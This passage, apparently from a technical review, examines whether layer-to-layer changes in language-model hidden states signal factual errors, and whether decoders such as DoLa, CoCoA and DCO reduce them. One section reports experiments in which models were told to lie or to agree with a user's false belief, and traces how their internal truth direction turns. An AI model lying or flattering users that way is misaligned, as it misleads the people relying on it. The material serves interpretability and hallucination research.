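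Reading every layer adds little if the classifier sees only one token. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the model's answer. Across five models, this beat a linear probe on the last layer by only 0.1 to 2.5 points. One likely reason is that the last layer's state still contains much of what earlier layers added. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread over possible words, beat both kinds of probe without using any hidden states.

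Probes also work poorly on kinds of question they weren't trained on. Damirchi and colleagues trained linear probes on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, was right on 83.7% of new BoolQ questions but only 50.6% on average across eight other datasets. One trained on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a text, fell from 88.6% to 62.6%. The probes probably learned wording or topics that correlated with right answers in one dataset. Damirchi and colleagues hoped that changes between layers would indicate correctness across more kinds of question.

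### The amount of change is a poor guide

The most direct test is to measure how hidden states move between layers and see whether that movement predicts errors. Damirchi and colleagues tried this before training a classifier on the full path. They measured the length of the displacement at each layer, how quickly that length changed, the angle between successive displacements, and the total distance a state travelled.

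The length of the displacement worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the measures consistently matched the accuracy the model already achieved by choosing the answer it gave the highest probability. In Qwen 2.5 14B, most of them beat guessing on most datasets, but none came close to the model's own accuracy. The researchers compared the movement for right and wrong answers without assuming that either should be larger. The paper's opening figure shows right answers following smoother paths than wrong ones, but its projection was fitted to the right and wrong labels, which exaggerates the difference.

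Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, make the clearest case that steadiness goes with correctness. For each generated token, they compare the state at every layer l with the state at the last layer L:

s(l) = cosine similarity of h(l) and h(L)

In examples from a conversational question-answering dataset, s fluctuated for longer in the early layers when the model was uncertain, and approached 1 more slowly. When the model was confident, s settled early and then rose quickly. Bu and colleagues turned this into two scores, split at the layer where the curve bends most sharply:

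stability = 1 − variance of s before the bend

convergence = average rise in s per layer after the bend

The stability score doesn't quite measure steadiness, because s also has a high variance when it rises smoothly. If s rises evenly through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the score is 0.95. If s jumps back and forth between 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.99, although most people would call the second path less stable.

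The researchers tested six Qwen and Llama models on four question-answering datasets. The stability score alone had an AUROC between 41% and 71%. In 10 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, it fell below 50%, which means right answers tended to have lower stability scores than wrong ones. The convergence score alone ranged from 47% to 68%.

An equal-weighted sum of the two scores did much better, with an AUROC of 62% to 84%, and beat every baseline. Bu and colleagues say the scores complement each other, but that doesn't easily explain some of the results. For Qwen 7B on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the separate scores were 41.0% and 49.8%, both below chance, and the combination reached 71.9%. The sum of two below-chance scores would normally be below chance too. The combined score also had almost no correlation with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning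 varies between several sampled answers, and that is odd for a score meant to capture the model's uncertainty. Until someone reproduces the combined result, the separate scores are better evidence on whether hidden states change more when an answer is wrong, and they give little support for that idea.

### Classifiers that read the whole path

Since simple measures failed, Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier on the displacements themselves. They appended a candidate answer to a question, ran the model on the combined text, and saved the displacement at every token and layer. A text of 40 tokens in a 32-layer model gives 1,280 vectors. The classifier is an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. It reads the first token's vectors layer by layer, then the second token's, and so on, and then estimates the probability that the answer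 is right.

They trained a separate classifier on each of eight datasets and tested it on the other seven and on a ninth. On average, it beat the middle-layer linear probe whichever dataset they trained it on. For three of the training sets, they also trained the same LSTM on the hidden states instead of the displacements. These are the average accuracies on the eight unseen datasets:

| Training set | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on displacements |
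|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

The unprocessed states did better than displacements by about four points after training on ARC-Challenge and were barely ahead after ARC-Easy. Displacements were clearly better only after OpenBookQA. The researchers think this is because OpenBookQA prompts usually include a paragraph of facts, whose wording can mislead a classifier that sees the full states. If they are right, displacement is a useful filter for some datasets but not a better sign of truth in general.

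The two inputs also contain nearly the same information. Adding the displacements to the starting vector recovers every hidden state, and subtracting neighbouring states recovers every displacement. The difference in accuracy therefore depends mostly on which format is easier for the LSTM to learn from. A displacement includes any fact the layer retrieved, so a classifier can do well with displacements without relying on their size.

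Most of the improvement over the linear probe seems to come from using many layers and tokens in order. After training on ARC-Challenge, the full method averaged 79.3% on unseen datasets. An LSTM given all the tokens at one layer averaged 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe, and one given only the last token at all layers averaged 73.7%. A network given every displacement but not their order averaged 73.2%.

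The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge was right on 96.9% of BoolQ questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself was right on only 85.1%. The higher score is suspicious because science questions are unlikely to teach a classifier more about answering BoolQ than BoolQ does. The classifier more likely picked up some regularity in how the test presents the answers.

The experiment also provides little evidence about a model's own errors, because the model only reads answers from the dataset. If it reads that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the displacements at "Sydney" may partly reflect how unlikely that word was in context. When the model writes "Sydney" itself, it has usually assigned that word a high probability. Damirchi and colleagues leave model-generated text to future work.

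### Where an update comes from

Zhang and colleagues do test generated answers, but their ICR score measures how much a layer's update to a token differs from the token's attention, rather than how much the hidden state changes. They first average the attention scores over all heads to see which earlier tokens the layer attended to. They then measure how strongly the update points toward each of those tokens' hidden states. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two patterns, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1.

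Suppose a token splits its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three tokens. The score is 0 if the update splits the same way, and about 0.37 if it splits 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as one driven by the MLP. Updates of different sizes can have the same score.

Their detector averages the score over the tokens of an answer, which leaves one number per layer, and feeds these numbers to a small classifier. The table compares its AUROC with that of Azaria and Mitchell's single-layer probe:

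| Model | HaluEval, probe → ICR | SQuAD, probe → ICR | HotpotQA, probe → ICR | TriviaQA, probe → ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0% → 84.4% | 71.8% → 81.4% | 81.9% → 84.1% | 77.5% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% → 80.0% | 69.3% → 74.6% | 77.5% → 79.2% | 82.3% → 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% → 76.0% | 71.1% → 76.3% | 77.0% → 79.8% | 76.5% → 73.3% |

The ICR detector also beat four other baselines, which used output probabilities, attention patterns or a probe for semantic entropy. It lost to the single-layer probe only on TriviaQA, in two of the three models. Those losses matter because TriviaQA is the most direct test of model memory among the four datasets. The gains were largest on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, so the detector may be better at catching answers that misuse a passage than misremembered facts.

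The detector's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% on new datasets, slightly less than the single-layer probe's 10.2%. In Gemma 2, the detector kept much of its accuracy when the researchers replaced the real attention pattern with a uniform one, so that the score measured only how evenly the update was spread over the earlier tokens. AUROC on HaluEval fell from 84.4% to 79.9%.

The detector is less reliable on individual words. In one example, the right answer was 100 hectares and the model's output was "18.5 hectares". When Zhang and colleagues applied the detector to each token, it gave the correct unit, "hectares", a 4% chance of being right and the incorrect digit "8" a 99% chance. They still count this result as a success.

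### Turning between neighbouring layers

Badu's detector comes closest to addressing how much a hidden state changes direction between layers. It rescales each hidden state, then computes the cosine disagreement between every pair of neighbouring layers. A small network receives these disagreements, a summary of the states themselves, and the change in that summary since the previous token.

On TruthfulQA, the full detector had an AUROC of 75.5% in Llama 3 8B. This was only slightly better than two slower methods, comparing the meaning of five sampled answers (74.1%) and checking the answer with a separate language model (74.8%). The changes between layers alone gave 70.1%, and the states alone gave 67.2%. Most of the information in the changes therefore seems to be in the states too, though each adds some that the other lacks.

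The comparison is also imprecise. Badu used 15% of each dataset for testing, which is about 123 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. With one answer per question and half the answers wrong, the standard error of such a score would be about 4 points. That is larger than the difference in score between using the changes and using the states, and much larger than the detector's lead over the slower methods. The paper also claims that the detector loses less than 3.5 points when transferred to other models and datasets, but its results include a loss of 4.3.

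The classifier doesn't have to treat more turning as a sign of a less reliable answer, although Badu's name for the disagreement between layers, "transition uncertainty", suggests that it does. It receives each layer's turning as a separate input, so it can learn that extra turning is a good sign at layer 10 and a bad sign at layer 25. A high score shows that the pattern of turning helps predict whether an answer is wrong, not that hidden states turn more overall when it is. The same caution applies to the disagreement scores that Subbalakshmi and colleagues use to choose between continuations, since they do assume that less disagreement is better.

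### Lies, mistakes and changes of direction

Hidden states can change in a large and orderly way when a model makes a false statement. Yang and colleagues studied this by instructing models to lie. For each layer, they calculated a truth direction, which is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. They calculated it once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, then compared the two directions by cosine similarity.

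In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were almost parallel in the early layers. From around layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. The researchers suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. The same thing happened when the model was instructed to agree with a user who wrongly believed, for example, that Beijing is a city in Serbia.

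The results were different for ordinary factual errors. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared questions the model got wrong at least eight times with those it got right at least eight times. On the questions it got wrong, true and false statements were harder to separate, and in the later layers the states formed curves instead of two clusters. Because there was no single truth direction, the researchers could not meaningfully measure whether it turned. They suggest that the model's knowledge of these facts is unstable or incomplete.

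They also trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie, using the paths of individual answers. It was right 90% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, but this figure does not measure how accurately it detects factual errors. With instructions it had not seen, its accuracy fell to 77%.

These detectors look for different signs of error. Bu and colleagues expect a wrong answer to settle late, while Zhang and colleagues look for a change in which parts of the model drive the update. Yang and colleagues found that hidden states turned in an organised way when a model lied but showed no clear direction when it was mistaken. If different kinds of false answer leave different traces, a method that only reduces change will work on some kinds and not others.

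### Wrong answers that may be steady

When a wrong answer is a common misconception, the hidden states may change no more between layers than they do for a right answer. If the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia appeared repeatedly in a model's training text, its MLPs might supply "Sydney" just as they supply "Paris" for France. The hidden states could then settle early on the wrong answer.

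Badu's result on TruthfulQA counts somewhat against this, since the detector did better than chance on questions designed to elicit misconceptions. But the detector was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so it may have learned which topics or styles of answer tend to go with errors. It also rated a right answer as riskier than a wrong one in about a quarter of comparisons. Output entropy scored only 54.2% on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if models state misconceptions confidently. But it did no better on HaluEval, so misconceptions may not explain the low score.

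Models can also be confidently wrong about things they know. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly across repeated attempts, then asked them again with a different opening to the prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. The models still got some of the questions wrong, even though the opening contains no false information and the prompt includes a worked example to guide them towards right answers.

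The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. In Mistral 7B with the child's opening, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% were above 0.9. Gemma 2 27B made its errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

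These errors don't seem to be random. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's opening with another in which a student named Bob only needs to pass a test. When they measured confidence by first-token probability, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36% for the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA. Random sets of errors of the same size would have overlapped by 8%.

The study measured certainty in the output, not movement in the hidden states, so it doesn't prove that hidden states stay steady during confident errors. But if confident answers settle early, as Bu and colleagues observed, these errors should too. A detector of unsettled states would then miss them, and a method that steadied the states would tend to preserve them. Simhi and colleagues also left out questions on which a model has a firm misconception, so their figures don't measure how often misconceptions cause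 confident errors.

### Right answers that need more movement

Hard questions pose the opposite problem for the hypothesis, because a right answer may require a hidden state to change a lot. For example, Yang and colleagues tested spatial reasoning by describing a scene and asking where an object was, either from the viewpoint given in the prompt or from another person's. When the question used the other person's viewpoint, the model had to swap left and right, and the direction that separates the two turned away from its usual orientation in the later layers, much as the truth direction did when the model lied.

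Here the turn was part of the computation that produced the right answer. The researchers had excluded cases in which the model failed the task. Holding the later states close to the earlier ones would favour the answer from the wrong viewpoint. For a model instructed to lie, the same restriction might help restore the true answer. The amount of turning alone can't show whether the model is turning towards the right answer or away from it.

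Factual questions can require several steps too. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to link the tower to France and then France to Paris. Its hidden states might move more on this question than on "What is the capital of France?" even when it answers both correctly. Models also make more mistakes on harder questions, so movement could correlate with errors across a dataset simply because both increase with difficulty. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions would help separate the effect of difficulty from any direct link between movement and errors. Simhi and colleagues found something similar in the output, where many right answers had low certainty even though the model had the relevant knowledge.

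### From predicting an error to causing it

A detector can identify errors accurately even if the signal it uses has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model lacks the facts to answer 30 out of 100 questions. Its hidden states move unusually far between layers on 24 of those 30, and on 14 of the 70 questions it answers correctly. A detector that flags this movement would catch 80% of the errors and wrongly flag 20% of the right answers. Reducing the movement on all 38 flagged questions would not supply the facts missing for 24 of them, and it might make some of the other 14 answers wrong.

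In this example, a missing fact causes both the movement and the error. An unfamiliar name could also cause both, since Ferrando and colleagues found that models' hidden states contain a signal for such names. Extra movement might also come from layers partly correcting a mistake, and suppressing that movement would then make the answer worse.

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing cause, but they studied lies rather than mistakes. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer honestly, but replaced the outputs of some attention heads with their average outputs from lying runs. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Replacing them also made the truth direction turn, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the direction. The researchers don't conclude that the turn causes the lie. The heads might cause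 both separately, and the researchers never changed the turn on its own.

Badu likewise describes the detector's results as correlations. To show that movement causes factual errors, an experiment would have to reduce the movement when a model is about to make an error, and check that the answer improves more than after a random edit of the same size. The detector may also raise its alarm too late to keep the wrong word out of the text. Badu reports that its risk score crossed the alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error.

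A detector can still reduce errors without stabilising the hidden states. Suresh and colleagues had a model answer normally, then used their detector to check the answer. If the detector flagged it, the model answered again using a decoding method that compares layers. This raised the share of answers without factual errors by 11.7% on average over normal decoding, and by 4.7% over using the layer-comparing method every time. The second gain suggests that the layer-comparing method introduces errors into some answers that were already right, so it helps most when used only on flagged answers.

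## Does comparing layers when choosing words reduce errors?

Comparing layers while choosing words reduces errors on some models and benchmarks, but the gains are uneven, and the best-known scores partly reflect how often a model declines to answer. These methods change which text the model writes without altering its hidden states. Two of them seem to contradict each other. DoLa (2023) favours words whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last, while CoCoA (February 2026) penalises text whose hidden states change direction between layers.

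### Favouring words that gain probability

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the logit lens to every second layer of LLaMA 7B as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. Predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers, but those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few. The researchers took this late change as a sign that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge, and designed DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) to amplify the change.

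For each new token, DoLa reads the word probabilities at a range of earlier layers and picks the layer M where they differ most from those at the final layer N. It then scores each word w:

score(w) = log (probability of w at layer N / probability of w at layer M)

The softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, where "Seattle" is plausible at every layer but "Olympia" gains probability in the upper ones. With invented numbers:

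| Word | Layer M | Layer N | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 11% |
| Olympia | 5% | 35% | 7 | 89% |

Greedy decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia". DoLa needs a filter, because a nonsense word that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have a ratio of 100 and be chosen over both cities. It considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability, which here means at least 4.5%.

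The same formula can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose "Canberra" rises from 30% to 40% while "Sydney" rises from 10% to 35%. Greedy decoding gives "Canberra", but DoLa gives "Sydney" because its probability grew by a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.3 for "Canberra". Halawi and colleagues produced this kind of late reversal with misleading examples, and DoLa would make it worse. Huang warns that growth across layers can reflect "an increasingly confident mistake" as easily as a recalled fact. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) similarly object, in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, that methods of this kind often assume the final layer is the most reliable.

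### What DoLa's scores measured

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA base models. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the results were:

| Model | Truthful, greedy → DoLa | Truthful and informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
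| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

With DoLa, the 33B model's joint score rose by 17.4 points while its truthfulness fell by 6.1. The model gave far fewer "I have no comment" replies, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful but uninformative. Out of every 100 questions, the number that got a true but uninformative answer fell from about 31 to 7. About 17 more got a true and informative answer, and about 6 more got a false one. Assuming every refusal was counted as true, the share of true answers among the questions the model attempted rose from 39% to 53%. So DoLa probably helped the model answer, but it also produced more false statements in total.

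The 7B model's 11.7-point gain in truthfulness is easier to interpret because that model rarely refused to begin with, so fewer refusals can't explain much of the gain. On FACTOR, a benchmark where the model must prefer a true continuation to false ones, the gains were smaller, between 0.2 and 3.7 points across the four models.

DoLa helped models trained for chat much less than early results had suggested. When Chen and colleagues tested it on three Llama 2 chat models, it raised exact-match scores in ordinary question answering by only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

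### Other signals from the layers

Later methods mostly keep DoLa's idea and change how they read or combine the layers. SLED (2024) also compares the final layer's word scores with those of earlier layers. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), SLED uses the comparison to estimate what the model knows, then moves the final scores toward that estimate by an approximate gradient step. In *DeLTa* (2025), He, Takase and colleagues apply linear regression to each word's scores across the layers and report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA. Das and colleagues extrapolate beyond the last layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose the earlier layer for each token.

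Comparing layers can't supply a fact that no layer contains. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which trains a policy to decide when to contrast layers, gives the example of a question about whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. With both greedy decoding and SLED, the model correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities. It still answered that Blue couldn't take part, because it had failed to retrieve or use the fact that he has a disability.

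Chen and colleagues' own method compares positions in the prompt instead of layers. They had found that right answers tend to be readable at a few particular prompt tokens, while wrong ones are spread more evenly. To measure this "in-context sharpness", they take one upper layer, usually around layer 26 of 32, and apply the logit lens at every prompt token to see how strongly each one favours a candidate word. A softmax turns these values into shares. The entropy E of the shares is low when a few tokens dominate, and the method favours words with low entropy:

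new probability ∝ e^(−λE) × old probability

In the paper's example, greedy decoding answers a question about hyposmia with "Hearing". The right answer, "Smell", is strongly readable at the token "Hyposmia", so the method ranks it above "Hearing". Entropy distinguished true from false answers with an AUROC of up to 0.76.

As the paper writes the formula, though, the adjustment is small. In a ten-token prompt, suppose one token favours a word as strongly as possible and the other nine don't favour it at all. With λ at 0.5, that word gains only about 4% on a word that no token favours, so the method should change the answer only when two words are nearly tied. The TruthfulQA results on the Llama 2 chat models again depend heavily on refusals:

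| Model | Truthful: greedy / DoLa / sharpness | Truthful and informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.9% / 61.1% / 63.2% | 55.8% / 58.5% / 59.1% | 12.7% / 7.2% / 9.7% |
| 13B | 66.5% / 68.1% / 64.3% | 57.5% / 60.0% / 62.3% | 13.6% / 13.0% / 5.5% |
| 70B | 68.8% / 71.8% / 65.7% | 47.1% / 54.3% / 55.7% | 30.0% / 23.0% / 15.7% |

The sharpness method had the best joint score at every size, but in the two larger models it gave more false answers than greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method led the models to answer some questions they would otherwise have refused, and that a few of those answers were wrong. The method raised exact match by 0.9 to 2.8 points on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues also report that such methods often create new errors while correcting old ones.

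A similar problem affects models that take images as input. The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the reported gains of contrastive decoding on POPE are misleading. A useful method has to make the model less likely to answer "yes" when the object is absent, but not when it is present.

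### How CoCoA penalises disagreement

CoCoA rests on the opposite intuition to DoLa's. Subbalakshmi and colleagues assume that the middle layers do most of the work of recalling facts, and that a successfully recalled fact leaves a stable hidden state there. Their decoder (whose name stands for Confusion and Consistency Aware) is a different method from the one in the 2025 paper *CoCoA* on conflicting knowledge. It works as follows:

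1. At each step, the decoder lists the tokens with at least 30% of the top token's probability. If there is only one, it writes that token, as greedy decoding would.
2. If there are several, the model continues from each of them to produce a candidate span, a short stretch of text of variable length.
3. For each span and each middle layer, the decoder averages the hidden states of the span's tokens into one vector. The middle layers are the middle third of the network, layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model.
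4. It computes a disagreement score from these vectors, combines it with the span's probability, and writes the span with the best result.

The paper offers two disagreement scores, both built from the cosine disagreement between two layers. With m and n for the first and last middle layers, N for the number of middle layers, and L for the final layer of the network:

ConMLDS = (1/N) × sum of the disagreements between layers j and j+1, for j from m to n−1

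fMLDS = (1/N) × sum of the disagreements between layers j and L, for j from m to n

ConMLDS measures how much the averaged state turns from one middle layer to the next, and fMLDS measures how far the middle layers point from where the state ends up. They can rank two spans in opposite orders. Suppose there are three middle layers and the state can point in any direction on a flat page:

| Directions in the middle layers | Final direction | ConMLDS | fMLDS |
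|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60° | 90° | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 60°, 120°, 60° | 90° | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The first state starts far from its final direction but turns steadily towards it, so its neighbouring layers mostly agree. The second swings back and forth around its final direction. ConMLDS penalises the second state more than the first, and fMLDS does the opposite. If instability means swinging back and forth, only ConMLDS measures it.

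The basic decoder subtracts the penalty from the log probability of the span, with α setting its strength:

score = log p − α × disagreement

The gated version multiplies the penalty by −log p, which is larger for less probable spans:

score = log p × (1 + α × disagreement)

Suppose the "Sydney" span has a probability of 45% and a disagreement of 0.5, while "Canberra" has 35% and 0.2. With α at 1, "Canberra" wins under the basic version, scoring −1.25 to −1.30 for "Sydney". "Sydney" wins under the gated version, −1.20 to −1.26, because the gate weakens the penalty on the more probable span. With α at 2.5, "Canberra" wins under both versions. If two spans have equal disagreement, neither version changes which one the decoder prefers.

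### Do CoCoA and DoLa conflict?

DoLa and CoCoA can favour the same word, because a large change in word probabilities doesn't require a large change in direction. Suppose the rescaling before the output gives every state a length of 20. If a state starts at a right angle to the vector for "Olympia" and turns 10 degrees towards it, the score for that word rises by about 3.5 points. Its probability grows about 32-fold relative to a word whose score stays the same. DoLa would strongly favour "Olympia", and CoCoA would barely penalise it because the cosine disagreement is only 0.015. A state can also turn a long way in directions that favour neither of two competing words, which CoCoA would penalise and DoLa would mostly ignore.

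DoLa and CoCoA also use hidden states from different positions. DoLa uses the position just before the new word, where the model is still predicting it. CoCoA, as the paper defines it, uses the positions of the candidate words, after the model has received them as input. Its score may therefore partly reflect how the model processes an unexpected word, rather than whether it recalled a fact. The two methods also use different layers. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, validation always selected DoLa's earlier layer from the upper half or upper third of the 7B, 13B and 33B models, and from the top quarter of the 65B model.

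fMLDS is more likely to conflict with DoLa. If a fact emerges only in the late layers, as Chuang and colleagues believe happens with names and dates, the middle layers may well point away from the final state, and fMLDS would penalise the same late change that DoLa rewards. Subbalakshmi and colleagues compare the two decoders but don't combine them, so nobody has tested how often they conflict. Huang's caution that layer disagreement "is not a factuality label" concerns DoLa, but it applies to CoCoA too, because neither score contains information about whether the words are true.

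### How much does the layer signal add?

CoCoA differs from greedy decoding in two ways, since it compares whole spans and also penalises disagreement. Setting α to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the comparison of spans by probability. Subbalakshmi and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with TruthfulQA, using the gated version and ConMLDS:

| Decoder | Truthful | Informative | Refusals | Joint score |
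|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.00% | 57.28% | 13.50% | 37.81% |
| CoCoA, α = 0 | 76.25% | 55.40% | 23.26% | 42.24% |
| CoCoA, α = 1 | 80.00% | 62.75% | 22.05% | 50.20% |

The layer signal accounts for 3.75 points of the 14-point gain in truthfulness, or about 27%; the other 10.25 points came without it. The signal accounts for a larger share of the gain in the joint score, 7.96 of 12.39 points, or about 64%.

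Most of that second contribution comes from answers being more informative. Excluding refusals, truthfulness was 60.7% with greedy decoding, 71.9% with α at zero and 73.7% with the penalty on. The penalty added less than 2 points to the truthfulness of the answers the model attempted, but raised the share that were informative from 72.2% to 82.6%. The gain in informativeness is useful, but it does little to support the hypothesis that disagreement between layers marks false statements.

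CoCoA also calculates the joint score differently from Chuang and colleagues. It multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, whereas they counted the answers that were both. For LLaMA 33B with greedy decoding, multiplying would give 43.1%, but only 31.7% of answers were both true and informative. Multiplying the percentages for attempted answers only, then scaling by the share attempted, reduces the distortion from refusals. This gives about 35%, 40% and 47% for the three rows of the table, so the layer signal still seems to add more to the joint score than spans do.

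The 3.75-point gain in truthfulness is less certain. The researchers say they used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but no whole number of answers out of 817 rounds to 66.00%. That figure and several others fit a sample of 400, for which each truthfulness score would have a standard error of about 2 points. Truthfulness also changes unevenly as α increases, from 81.00% at α = 6 to 76.74% at α = 10 and 80.58% at α = 50, which suggests noise of a few points. The researchers also tuned α for Llama on the benchmark they report, so the best setting may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

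The paper's significance tests show that the full CoCoA score separates supported answers from hallucinated ones, with p-values below 10⁻²⁴ on TruthfulQA, but they don't settle whether comparing layers reduces errors. The score includes the log probability of the text, which might separate the answers without the layer comparison. The tests also use answers supplied by the datasets, not the outputs of the different decoders. A more direct control would be to shuffle the disagreement scores among the candidate spans and check whether the gain disappears.

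The choice of layers is uncertain too. In the comparison of layer ranges, layers 10 to 21 had the best joint score, 48.14%, followed by several narrower middle ranges at 45% to 46%. Using all layers gave 42.79%, hardly better than using no penalty. However, the row for layers 10 to 21 is labelled ConMLDS but repeats the fMLDS figures from elsewhere in the paper. ConMLDS scored 50.20% at the same setting. Either the label is wrong or the table uses a different score for layers 10 to 21 than for the other ranges.

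### Where CoCoA did not help

Subbalakshmi and colleagues also tested CoCoA on four other models, again with TruthfulQA, but don't report the zero-penalty control for them. This table uses the gated version:

| Model | Joint score: greedy | DoLa | CoCoA, ConMLDS | CoCoA, fMLDS | Refusals, greedy → ConMLDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.81% | 44.10% | 50.20% | 49.46% | 13.50% → 22.05% |
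| Mistral 7B | 49.90% | 48.70% | 53.41% | 52.92% | 20.25% → 15.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.55% | 32.09% | 42.33% | 44.75% | 6.00% → 6.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 42.69% | 27.51% | 40.23% | 39.24% | 22.50% → 37.25% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.15% | 34.28% | 51.88% | 51.62% | 18.75% → 18.46% |

CoCoA's large gain on Llama did not carry over to the Qwen models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, truthfulness rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, but refusals rose by nearly 15 points. Among the questions the model answered, truthfulness fell slightly, from 60.0% to 59.4%, so the apparent improvement came from answering fewer questions. DoLa did much worse on the Qwen models. It raised refusals in Qwen 2.5 14B from 22.5% to 54.5%, whereas it had lowered them in the original LLaMA models. The prompt made refusing easy by telling the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain.

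In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose by more than 8 points. The penalty doesn't seem to be the cause, since refusals were slightly more common without it. Comparing whole spans was enough on its own to favour them. Some of these refusals were marked correct in the paper, including one where the question didn't say which country it meant. When asked for the biggest university in the country, the model named Berkeley under greedy decoding but said it had no comment under CoCoA. In other cases, the decoder corrected a misconception. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, the model answered Claudette Colvin instead of Rosa Parks.

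Outside TruthfulQA, the gains were mostly small. On Natural Questions, CoCoA raised Qwen 2.5 14B's exact match from 48.3% to 51.2%, but the share of answers an AI judge marked correct fell slightly, from 89.8% to 89.0%. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.8%, or about 16 more problems out of 1,319. The share of summaries judged free of unsupported claims rose from 73.1% to 76.9% on XSum and from 73.0% to 74.3% on SAMSum.

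On NQ-Swap, every CoCoA setting scored below greedy decoding on exact match in all three models tested. The largest drop was in Qwen 2.5 14B, from about 45% (the paper gives both 44.91% and 45.20%) to 41%. The lower scores might mean that CoCoA repeated fewer false statements from the altered passages. But the model might only have phrased the same answers differently, since the AI judge, which also checked answers against the altered passage, scored CoCoA about a point higher than greedy decoding.

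## Does holding hidden states close to an anchor reduce errors?

No experiment has yet shown that holding hidden states close to an anchor reduces factual errors in general. The most direct attempt, Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization (DCO), made two Llama 3 models better at following instructions and at answering from an accurate passage. Recall from memory improved less, and the larger model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA and NQ-Swap. The tests also lacked the controls that would show whether the anchor caused the gains.

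### How DCO works

Zhao and colleagues, who published DCO in July 2026, suspect that errors arise when an attention head writes something at right angles to what the model has computed so far. DCO shrinks such contributions while the model runs, without any training. It does the following in each of a range of middle-to-late layers:

1. It takes the hidden state x that enters the layer and keeps only its direction. This is the anchor, c. RMSNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and the bars stand for length:

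   c = RMSNorm(x) / ‖RMSNorm(x)‖

2. It splits the vector that each head adds, o, into a part that lies along the anchor and a part at right angles to it:

   parallel part = (o · c) c

   orthogonal part = o − parallel part

3. It measures how much of the head's output is orthogonal. The ratio is 0 if the output lies entirely along the anchor and 1 if it is at right angles:

   ρ = ‖orthogonal part‖ / ‖o‖

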